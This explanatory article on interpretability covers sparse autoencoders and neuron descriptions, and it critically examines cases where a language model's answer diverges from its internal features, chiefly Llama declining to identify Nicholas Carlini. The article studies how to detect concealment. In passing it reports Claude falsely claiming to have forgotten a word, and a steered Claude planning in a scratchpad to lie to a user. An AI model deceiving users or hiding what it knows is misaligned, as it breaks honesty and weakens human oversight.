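# Comparing a language model's answers with the features active inside it

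## What features are, and how they are compared with an answer

A language model computes a large set of intermediate numbers to produce each word, and the user never sees them. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and can read some of them as concepts. For example, one pattern tends to appear when a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another when a piece of code contains a bug. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answer with the concepts active inside the model as it answered, and sometimes the two do not match. In the best-known case, Meta's model Llama 3.1 answered that it did not know who Nicholas Carlini is, while units with descriptions about cybersecurity were active. How to interpret such a mismatch depends on where the units and their descriptions come from, and on which of several measurements the researchers made.

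### From tokens to activations

Llama, Claude and Gemma are all transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers use collections of neurons to process the information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Both add their results to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Halfway up the stack, the vector at the word "bridge" may also carry information about which bridge it is and what city it stands in. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the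 scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The word can also mean how strongly a single unit fires. The MLP layers consist of neurons, but reading a model neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

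The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. As a result, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and a neuron described as "cybersecurity" may also respond to several things that the description leaves out. *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats this as the basic obstacle to describing neurons, and deals with it by sorting the texts that activate a neuron into clusters by meaning.

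### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover the directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

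The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a learned vector, *b*ᵢ a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up feature directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector **b**:

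$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

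A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the SAE has three features: cybersecurity with direction (1, 0), a person's name with direction (0, 1), and cookery with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these same three vectors, with all constants at zero. For a token with activation (2, 1), the encoder gives cybersecurity 1×2 + 0×1 = 2 and the name feature 0×2 + 1×1 = 1. Cookery gets −0.6×2 − 0.8×1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder adds 2×(1, 0) and 1×(0, 1) and gets back (2, 1) exactly. A token purely about cookery would have the activation (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder would give 0, 0 and 1. Both raw numbers change when the subject turns to cookery, so neither belongs to one concept, but each feature is active only when its own concept is present.

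Other combinations of the three directions also add up to (2, 1) with no error, such as cybersecurity at 2.6, name at 1.8 and cookery at 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.54 for that version and 0.30 for the sparse one, so training produces the one without cookery. The penalty also makes every strength in this kind of SAE slightly too low. Reducing each of the two active features by 0.05 raises the error to 0.005 but lowers the penalty to 0.29, so the total falls from 0.30 to 0.295. Newer designs avoid this, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. A TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the remaining values unchanged, and its penalty depends only on how many features are active, not on their strengths.

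Real SAEs are much larger and much less exact. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The set of features also depends on the size of the SAE. For example, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

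Even so, the features differ from the neurons and are easier to interpret. For 82% of the features the team sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The team also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, much more so than the features.

### How a feature gets its description

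Training gives each feature an index number and a direction, and another language model usually names it afterwards. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small open model, and kept the 16 passages on which each of 36,864 SAE features fired most strongly. They marked the token in each passage where the feature fired, then used a prompt, printed in the paper, to ask GPT5-mini for a short description starting with "This neuron captures...". The field uses "neuron" loosely, and here it refers to an SAE feature. Some of the descriptions are clear, such as the one for feature 3522, which covers keyboard keys and shortcuts such as Ctrl and Alt. The description of feature 11714 covers file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and it is hard to say what concept that is.

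To score a feature's description, McDougall and colleagues give a model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and ask which passages make the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description for about a thousand activations of each of four features, which they had picked because their meanings seemed plain. The text matched the description where a feature fired strongly, but matched less closely where it fired weakly. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to determine whether a feature fires every time its concept comes up.

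Other methods use more than the top passages. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, now also uses the output tokens that a feature makes more likely. This helps with features that produce a particular word rather than recognise a topic. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates its text from the feature's decoder direction.

For a comparison with an answer, the weak end of the scale is where trouble is most likely. A description summarises the texts at the top, and the prompt under study may look nothing like them. A feature that fires at 5% of its maximum on an unusual question has a much looser claim to its name than one that fires at 80%. (How far descriptions hold up at all is a separate question with its own literature.)

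### Three measurements

The simplest thing to report is which features fired on the prompt, at which tokens, and how strongly. These activations are also the weakest evidence about the answer, because a model represents a lot of information that it does not use.

Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular output token. Researchers choose two candidate tokens, take the difference between their logits, and compute the gradient **g**, which gives the change in that difference for a small change in each number of the activation. The attribution of feature *i* is then

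$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

In the toy case, suppose **g** is (0.1, 0.9). The cybersecurity feature gets 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the name feature gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The name feature therefore matters more than four times as much for this choice of word, even though it fires half as strongly.

Something similar happens in a real model. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model has to get from Bryant to the Lakers or Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento. Features for these steps were active but ranked low by strength, with the Lakers feature 70th, California 97th, and one for Los Angeles 162nd. To find out which features mattered, the team set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model. The ten features with the largest effect included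 only three of the ten most active, but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Across the team's case studies, attribution and the effect of zeroing had a correlation of 0.8. The team calls the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, and on other prompts the method mostly found features of the input or the output, with no interesting steps between.

Steering, the third measurement, covers two experiments. One is the zeroing just described, which shows whether a feature mattered for this answer. The other raises a feature above its natural level. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the description fits what the feature does, but poor evidence about any ordinary answer, since the feature never reaches that level on its own. The team also raised a feature for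 hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, and the model wrote racist text. They note that this does not mean it would do so in normal operation.

### Attribution graphs and the tools in use

Basic attribution connects a feature to the output. An attribution graph also connects features to each other, which shows a chain of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to an SAE but has features that reproduce what the MLP layers compute. The graph's nodes are active features, input tokens, candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight that links them, with the model's attention patterns frozen. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the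 team prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of its nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers Austin, and in the graph the Dallas features feed Texas features, which join with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They treat every graph as a hypothesis until it passes such a test, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

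Several of these tools are now open to anyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It lists studying discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state among the intended uses. The release includes versions that McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned on chat conversations. These are useful here because comparisons with an answer nearly always involve a chat model, and the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained without chat data. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs on the residual stream with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, for tying features to a behaviour, and transcoders for attribution graphs.

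Neuronpedia hosts these and many others, including SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. A visitor can look up the passages that activate a feature most strongly, enter a prompt to see which features fire, steer the model, or draw an attribution graph. Since May 2026 the site has also offered natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation into sentences and another rebuilds the activation from them. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so neuron-level comparisons continue. The code library *circuit-tracer* also computes attribution graphs, and it lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output.

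Some researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Google DeepMind says in the same announcement that it has deprioritised fundamental research on them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the results behind this scepticism in *Position*, including a set of 113 classification tasks on which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. They argue that SAEs do worse than other methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, but are strong when the researcher does not. If that is right, SAEs suit the start of a comparison, when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts are involved in an answer. A simpler classifier may well do better once there is a specific concept to test for.

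### Kinds of divergence

The mildest divergence is omission, where a concept is active but the answer doesn't mention it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself and removed the features that also fired on similar questions about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts. Most omissions mean little, because a hundred or more features are active at every token and no answer could mention them all. The team also point out that a model may use emotion features to write that it has no emotions.

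An unspoken step of reasoning is an intermediate result that the model uses without writing it down. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may use "Texas" as a step before answering "Austin". The answer doesn't conflict with the unspoken step.

The mismatch is sharper when a model says it does not know something while features connected with the subject are active, as happened when Llama 3.1 was asked about Carlini.

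A contrary statement is an answer that asserts something the evidence from inside the model contradicts. In a small example from Templeton and colleagues, they asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had forgotten the word, although a transformer cannot do this because the word stays in its input. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team held that feature at twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

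### Four claims

Reports of a divergence tend to slide between four claims of very different strength. Take a model that answers "I don't know" to a question about some person while a cybersecurity feature is active. One might conclude that:

1. the concept of cybersecurity is represented in the model at that moment;
2. the concept affects the answer;
3. the model knows that this person works in cybersecurity;
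4. the model is withholding what it knows.

For the concept to count as represented, the feature should fire well above its usual background level and stay inactive on similar prompts that don't involve the concept. Its description should also fit texts that weren't used to write it. Finding no active feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

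Showing that a feature affects the answer requires attribution or, better, an intervention, in which researchers set the feature to zero and check whether the answer changes as the feature's description predicts. A second question on the same subject is a useful control. The California feature had a large effect when the correct answer to a question about Kobe Bryant was a state capital, and a small effect when it was his team's biggest rival. A feature merely related to Bryant should have had about the same effect on both answers.

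Knowing a fact is different from having a feature active, because a feature usually represents a topic and a fact is a link between things. "Cybersecurity" can be active at a person's name because the model has learned who the person is, because the question hints at the field, or because the name resembles others that appear in security papers. A workable test of knowledge is whether the model can produce the fact under some condition, such as a rephrased question or a multiple-choice format, more reliably than it produces equally specific facts about people who do not exist. Most of the evidence for this test comes from the model's outputs. In the London boroughs example, too, Claude's list rather than its features established what it knew.

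To show that a model is withholding a fact, researchers need evidence that it has learned the fact and that something in its computation keeps the fact out of the answer. Withholding need not involve a motive. The model may instead have failed to recall the fact on this wording, or the association may have been too faint to support an answer. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to find the part of the computation that blocks the answer, remove it, and get the correct fact. They would also have to show that the same change does not simply make the model guess, for instance by testing it on invented names. Finding a feature for deception or secrecy would not be enough. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

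The forgotten-word experiment comes closest to meeting the standard but falls short. The model clearly knew the word, because it was in the prompt. Raising the conflict feature made the model reveal the word, and so did raising a second feature, for openness and honesty. But the conflict feature was already active when the model falsely claimed to have forgotten the word. Since raising it further led the model to tell the truth, that feature is very unlikely to have been what kept the model from saying the word. The experiment doesn't show what did, or whether the model was just playing along with an odd request.

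## Single cases: a model that says it does not know a researcher

Nicholas Carlini is known for his research on attacks against machine-learning systems. In 2024 the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B often declined to answer "Who is Nicholas Carlini?". Meng, Huang and colleagues asked the model this question through Monitor, an interface that lists the neurons active during a conversation. While the model declined, the active neurons included some with descriptions about cybersecurity and others for conferences of the ACM, a professional society for computing.

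Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported the case in *Monitor* (October 2024), one of its first publications. In a letter announcing the lab, its founders wrote that they wanted users to be able to search for moments when features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output. The Carlini case is a milder mismatch, since nothing in it points to deception.

### The biography and the poker

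Meng and colleagues next looked for neurons associated with not knowing and reduced their activation. Llama then produced biographical details about Carlini, including a PhD in computer security, which fits his career, and an interest in poker, which the team had not known about.

The PhD is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had stored facts about Carlini. Once neurons for cybersecurity and academic conferences are active, a doctorate in computer security is an obvious guess about anyone, so the model could have produced it from the broad association alone. Neither group of neurons points to poker, though. If Carlini does play poker, the model had probably stored a fact about him. If he doesn't, the intervention made the model make up a hobby. The team's surprise doesn't show which happened, since people are just as surprised by a made-up hobby as by a real one they hadn't heard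 of.

In December 2024 Carlini let a series of language models write his home page. He explains in *Letting Language Models Write my Website* (Carlini, 2024) that he made a good subject because models usually have a little information about him. They get his field roughly right and make things up when pressed for details. The page by OpenAI's o1-mini contained 43 distinct statements about him, of which 32 were completely false, nine had major errors and two were correct. He chose that model partly because it was so bad at facts, and he kept asking it for more detail, which he says makes invention much more likely. These numbers therefore don't carry over to one short answer from Llama. Still, a false poker hobby would fit the same pattern of a correct field followed by invented details. Turning down a model's "don't know" neurons similarly pushes it to give an answer when it lacks the information.

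Meng and colleagues give a second example, Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher at MIT. They concede that simply asking the model to guess also reveals this kind of information.

That concession supports the claim that the model knows something. If Llama names the right field when asked to guess, the association can affect its output without anyone altering its neurons. But the concession also makes "withholding" a less natural description. Chat models tend to decline to answer about names they don't recognise well, and a faint association could easily be too weak for a flat statement but strong enough for a guess. A person who half remembers a name behaves the same way, and we wouldn't call that withholding.

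### How Monitor chooses what to display

The units in this case are the model's own neurons rather than features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their descriptions come from a companion project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 in each of 32 layers, at a cost of about $21,000. They found neurons useful for understanding the model without the expense of training SAEs.

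Each neuron in this model can take large negative or large positive values, so each has two descriptions. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

To describe a neuron, the team first searched a million chat conversations and a large sample of web pages for the passages that drove it to its most extreme values. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini then proposed 25 descriptions. Another model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of passages that hadn't been used to write it. The team kept the description whose predictions correlated most strongly with the real values.

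The selection step matters a lot. For one neuron in the last layer, the winning description was word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", with a score of 0.86. Another candidate, technical information and official documentation, scored 0.01. If that description had gone into the database, it would have labeled a neuron for two letters as one about technical subjects.

On a test with 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, which corresponds to a little over a third of the variation. The average was 0.55 for a human expert who could revise their attempts. With a simulator that had no special training for the task, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. The neuron fired very strongly on 20 of every 25 passages used for scoring, so the scores provide little information about moderate activations. Choi and colleagues add that the neurons that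 most influence an output often have activations outside the extreme range that the descriptions cover.

Monitor uses these descriptions and selects which neurons to show. Raw activations aren't comparable across neurons, because some neurons routinely reach values that others never do. Monitor divides each activation by an extreme quantile, the value that the neuron exceeds on only one token in 100,000. Suppose one neuron has a quantile of 4 and an activation of 6, and another has a quantile of 0.5 and an activation of 1. Their scores are 1.5 and 2, so the second ranks higher even though its raw activation is much smaller.

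The remaining steps make the list readable. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail, based on the code that Transluce released, which may differ a little from the October 2024 version. Monitor keeps activations that are extremely high or extremely low and drops neurons whose descriptions it hasn't marked as interesting. GPT-4o-mini shortens the remaining descriptions, and an embedding model turns each into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm then merges groups of descriptions as long as the average distance between them is below 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini gives each group a title. Monitor displays groups of three or more neurons.

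So "cybersecurity" on the screen is the title of a group of summaries. Each summary is a shortened version of a description, and each description was the best of 25 attempts to characterise a neuron's most extreme passages. Choi and colleagues' score covers only the description. Dasdan and colleagues point out that nothing in the pipeline checks a group's title against the activations. (The descriptions can also change when the method of producing them changes.)

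Monitor's code scores each neuron on every token in the conversation, including the chat template and the model's own reply, and keeps the token with the highest score. This matters for the Carlini case because a refusal might include a phrase like "he may be a researcher", which could bring neurons for research into the display. Those neurons would then reflect what the model had just written rather than anything it had left out.

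### How many neurons should fire anyway

The quantile makes it possible to estimate how much activity to expect when nothing special is going on. Each neuron passes its upper threshold on one token in 100,000, so the number that pass it on an average token is

$$458{,}752 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \approx 4.6$$

This holds whether or not the neurons fire independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Including the lower tail doubles the figure to about 9.2 neurons per token. A 100-token conversation, including the template, the question and a polite refusal, would then show up to 920 neurons before Monitor removes the uninteresting ones.

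Three of the 920 neurons could be about cybersecurity by chance. Suppose a reader would accept one neuron description in 500 as being about cybersecurity, an invented but plausible figure. The expected number among 920 is then 1.8, and if the neurons fire independently, the chance of getting three or more is about 28%. With 500 tokens, the expected number is 9, and getting three or more is almost certain.

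Looking only at the name gives a very different result. "Nicholas Carlini" might take up three tokens, on which about 28 neurons would pass a threshold. The chance that three or more of them concern cybersecurity is less than one in 30,000. Neurons on related subjects tend to fire together, so the true chance is higher, perhaps much higher. Even so, a group of cybersecurity neurons on the name would be real evidence of an association, whereas the same group spread over the whole conversation could easily be a coincidence.

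Results from Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the estimate is too low. They put 54 moral questions to the same Llama model and saved everything that Monitor displayed by default. The lists contained between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons per question, or 8% to 18% of all the neurons in the MLP layers. They capped replies at 600 tokens. For a conversation of 700 tokens, the calculation above gives about 6,400 neurons, so the real lists were roughly five to thirteen times as long. Neurons therefore passed the one-in-100,000 threshold often in this setting, perhaps because the text on which Transluce measured the thresholds differed a good deal from long answers about ethics.

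The groups were numerous too, from 286 to 755 per question, and many had no visible connection with the subject. One question was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The largest groups were:

| Title of the group (shortened) | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Medical and scientific terminology | 172 |
| Trains and railways | 113 |
| Mathematics and proofs | 110 |
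| Law and courts | 89 |
| Biblical references | 82 |

The highest-ranked group about ethics was eighth, with 77 neurons, tied with a group about sports. Sports was among the ten largest groups for eight of the 17 questions in this set. It was the sixth largest for a question about abortion law, but that does not show that Llama regards the question as one about sports.

Some of the other groups seem to respond to the wording of a question. The trolley problem mentions people who are tied up, and the list for it includes a group about medical restraint and bondage. A surname can have similar associations, so neurons for ACM conferences might fire on any name that looks like "Carlini".

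Llama may still have learned something about Carlini. Two related groups, cybersecurity and ACM conferences, together fit him better than either would alone, and the question "Who is...?" contains no hint about his field. But a reader who already knows who Carlini is will probably find a group that fits him among hundreds.

### Testing the case properly

The most useful control is to ask Llama about people who don't exist. The invented names should come from the same range of languages as the real ones, and some should combine Carlini's surname with a different first name. If cybersecurity neurons are equally active for the invented names, the association is with the sound of the name or the form of the question.

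Asking the model about real researchers in other fields tests whether the active neurons change with the person. Questions about botanists should activate neurons related to plants, and questions about medieval historians should activate neurons related to manuscripts. If neurons related to cybersecurity and computing conferences are active for all of them, those neurons may just be responding to a request for an academic's biography.

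Templeton and colleagues had already used a version of this in May 2024 to search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the strongest features on a single prompt often related to punctuation, syntax or particular words. So they wrote several prompts about the same concept and some without it, and kept the features that fired on every prompt about the concept and on none of the others.

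Someone must also match the groups to people without knowing who the people are. Meng and colleagues knew Carlini's field before they looked at the display. They knew Torralba's even better, since Schwettmann, one of the team, had published with him. Blind matching would remove this advantage. One could take 40 people, five from each of eight fields, give a judge only the groups that fired on each name, and ask for that person's field. A judge who picked fields at random would get about five right, and ten or more only about 2% of the time, so a score of 25 would be hard to attribute to chance.

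The steering should also be tested on invented names, since turning down the "don't know" neurons might make the model produce biographical details, such as a PhD or a hobby, for any name. The comparison should also include simply asking the model to guess, which takes little effort and may work just as well.

*Monitor* demonstrated a tool, and the Carlini case works well for that purpose. It shows how someone might come to think that a model has associations it doesn't mention. As evidence about Llama, the case supports only the claim that concepts from Carlini's field were represented somewhere in the conversation. Without the controls, even their connection to Carlini himself is uncertain.

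### Bible verses and decimals

The same publication contains a stronger experiment on a different failure. Llama often chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and Monitor showed activity in neurons whose descriptions were about Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so Llama may have called 9.11 bigger because it partly treated the numbers as verse references.

Meng and colleagues tested this by setting the Bible-verse neurons to zero. The model's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. When they zeroed random neurons instead, accuracy stayed between 54% and 57%.

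This is much better evidence than anything in the Carlini case. The correct answer is known in advance, the result is a rate instead of a single reply, and the comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have helped. With only two possible answers, 55% is barely better than chance, so a rise of 21 points is large. Nearly a quarter of the answers are still wrong, so the Bible-verse neurons can't be the only cause of the errors.

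Random neurons are a fairly weak comparison, though, because zeroing them would remove far less from the computation unless the team chose ones that were just as active on the question. A stricter test would zero an equally active group with an irrelevant description, such as one of those sports groups.

Even a perfect control would show only that these neurons affect the answer. Whether they do so because they represent the Bible depends on the accuracy of their descriptions, which the team had reasons to doubt. In the companion report, Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that fired on examples with nothing biblical in them. They suggest that superposition, in which several concepts share the same neurons, may be responsible and could itself cause errors. If so, zeroing the neurons helps because it removes interference with the comparison of numbers, not because of any link to verse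 numbering. The 82 biblical neurons that Dasdan and colleagues found for the trolley problem also support this explanation, since that question contains no chapter or verse.

Another explanation, given in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that this kind of mistake comes from the way models split numbers into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens ranks 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9.

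Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, returned to the 9.8 question in the same Llama model and found that the answer depended on the format of the prompt. When the question stood between "Q:" and "A:", the model was wrong every time. In a plainer format that ended with "Answer:", it was right every time. With the official chat template, the paper gives the error rate as 95% in one passage and 100% in another. Sandoval then copied the output of the tenth attention layer from a run in the plain format into a run in the Q&A format, and the model gave the correct answer in all 1,000 trials. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error.

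He then narrowed the effect to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. He reports that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads in that layer were enough to correct the answer, and that the odd-numbered heads never were. This result is strange enough to need independent replication before anyone builds on it. The trials also ran at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable token each time, so a thousand runs of one prompt are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Although he states that the repair worked for four of five pairs of numbers, his detailed results show it working for one.

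In the Q&A format, Llama got two of the five pairs wrong (9.8 and 9.11, 10.9 and 10.11) and three right (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25). The token explanation predicts errors on all five, because each pair should mislead a model that compares the digits after the point as whole numbers. The Bible explanation doesn't account for the results either, because 8:7 and 8:12 work as verse references just as well as 9:8 and 9:11. Both wrong answers involved an 11 after the point. Five pairs are far too few to support a theory, but they are enough to show that neither explanation is complete.

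Sandoval also tried to fix the error by steering neurons. He picked the eight whose activity rose most in the failing format and moved them back towards their values in the working format, but this didn't help. His result doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues, who chose neurons by description rather than by activity. To check that the eight neurons were related to the decimal question, Sandoval ran an unrelated prompt, "Who is Nicholas Carlini?", and found them almost inactive. The cybersecurity neurons in the Carlini case need the same kind of check, using questions about other people.

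If a few characters around a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, they might also turn "I don't know" into a name and a field. An experimenter could test this by having Llama continue sentences such as "Nicholas Carlini is a", using both real and invented names.

Other people have used Monitor in the same way. One reader who commented on Transluce's launch letter had asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and the model said zero. Monitor displayed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two. The rupee explanation may be right, but it rests on one question, with no random neurons suppressed for comparison. The evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence in the 9.8 case was before Meng and colleagues took any measurements.

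### The forgotten word

The case in which Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word is a few months older than Monitor and has a different strength. Templeton and colleagues knew the claim was false, and they knew which word the model should produce if the steering worked. Meng and colleagues had no such standard for the poker.

Templeton and colleagues also used different units, SAE features, and read them immediately before the reply, so the model's own wording couldn't have activated them. They say the request to forget reliably produces an untruthful answer, which makes it less likely that the steered reply was due to chance.

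The steering gives less clear evidence about the cause. Raising either of two very different features, internal conflict or honesty, made Claude reveal the word, so the original answer may just have been easy to change. Raising a few unrelated features by the same amount would test that. If a feature for transit infrastructure also made Claude reveal the word, the descriptions of the other two features would not explain why they had that effect.

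Steering can also create concealment where there was none. In a separate experiment, the team held a feature for secrecy and discretion at five times its maximum, and Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This result is not evidence that Claude was already keeping a secret. For the same reason, a biography that Llama writes after someone turns down its "don't know" neurons needs checking against the facts before it counts as something the model knew.

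### Later work

All of these cases are from 2024 and involve models that newer ones have long surpassed. The follow-up studies have mostly used the same Llama model. Dasdan and colleagues chose it in 2026 because Transluce had described all of its neurons, but they studied moral questions rather than people's names.

Sandoval tried the decimal question on other models, with ten runs each. Among the instruction-tuned versions, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 70% of the time, Mistral 7B 25%, and two small Gemma models 10% and 5%. Rates of 25% and 5% are impossible with ten runs, so these are rough figures at best. They still suggest that the error rate varies widely between models and that size alone doesn't remove the mistake. None of the models is newer than Llama 3.1.

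The Carlini question has had no comparable follow-up in these studies. Sandoval used it only to check his decimal neurons. Repeating it on current models would be easier now that Neuronpedia hosts neurons from nine models. The work would have to start with people whom a current model still declines to identify and a list of invented names to compare them with.

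## Intervention experiments on names and on race

Turning down "don't know" neurons in Llama led it to produce a biography of Nicholas Carlini, but a single reply isn't enough to establish what such neurons do on ordinary questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name, then changed the activity of those features while the model answered a large set of questions.

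### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, with about 7,500 to 10,900 of each. They prompted two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. "Known" therefore means known to the model, however famous the person or film is. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name.

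Each SAE feature's score was the difference between how often it fired on the last token of known names and of unknown names. A feature that fires on 60% of unknown films and 5% of known ones scores 0.55. To find general features, each one was ranked by its lowest score across the four types of name, and any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The top feature for known names fires on "Michael Jordan", and the top feature for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

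The team named these features for the two groups they separated, so the labels did not depend on a written description. The features also worked on 283 songs released after the models' training. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature fired on 53% of these titles and the known-name feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, on which the team repeated the search, the figures were 76% and 13%. On ordinary web text, the features' correlation with how predictable a token is was never above 0.07 in any of the three models. This counts against the possibility that the features only track predictability, which was a worry because the words of a famous title are easier to predict.

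The team then steered the chat versions of the models. In Gemma 2 2B, raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown names, whatever their type. Editing the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly.

Individual replies show both kinds of error. Gemma normally answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-name feature raised, it replied that it couldn't provide such details. It normally declined to answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but with the known-name feature raised, it invented a date of birth for him, August 1, 1994. The Carlini case lacked this control.

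Llama 3.1 8B differed only in that raising the known-name feature didn't make the model answer more often. Raising the unknown-name feature again increased refusals, and removing it reduced them.

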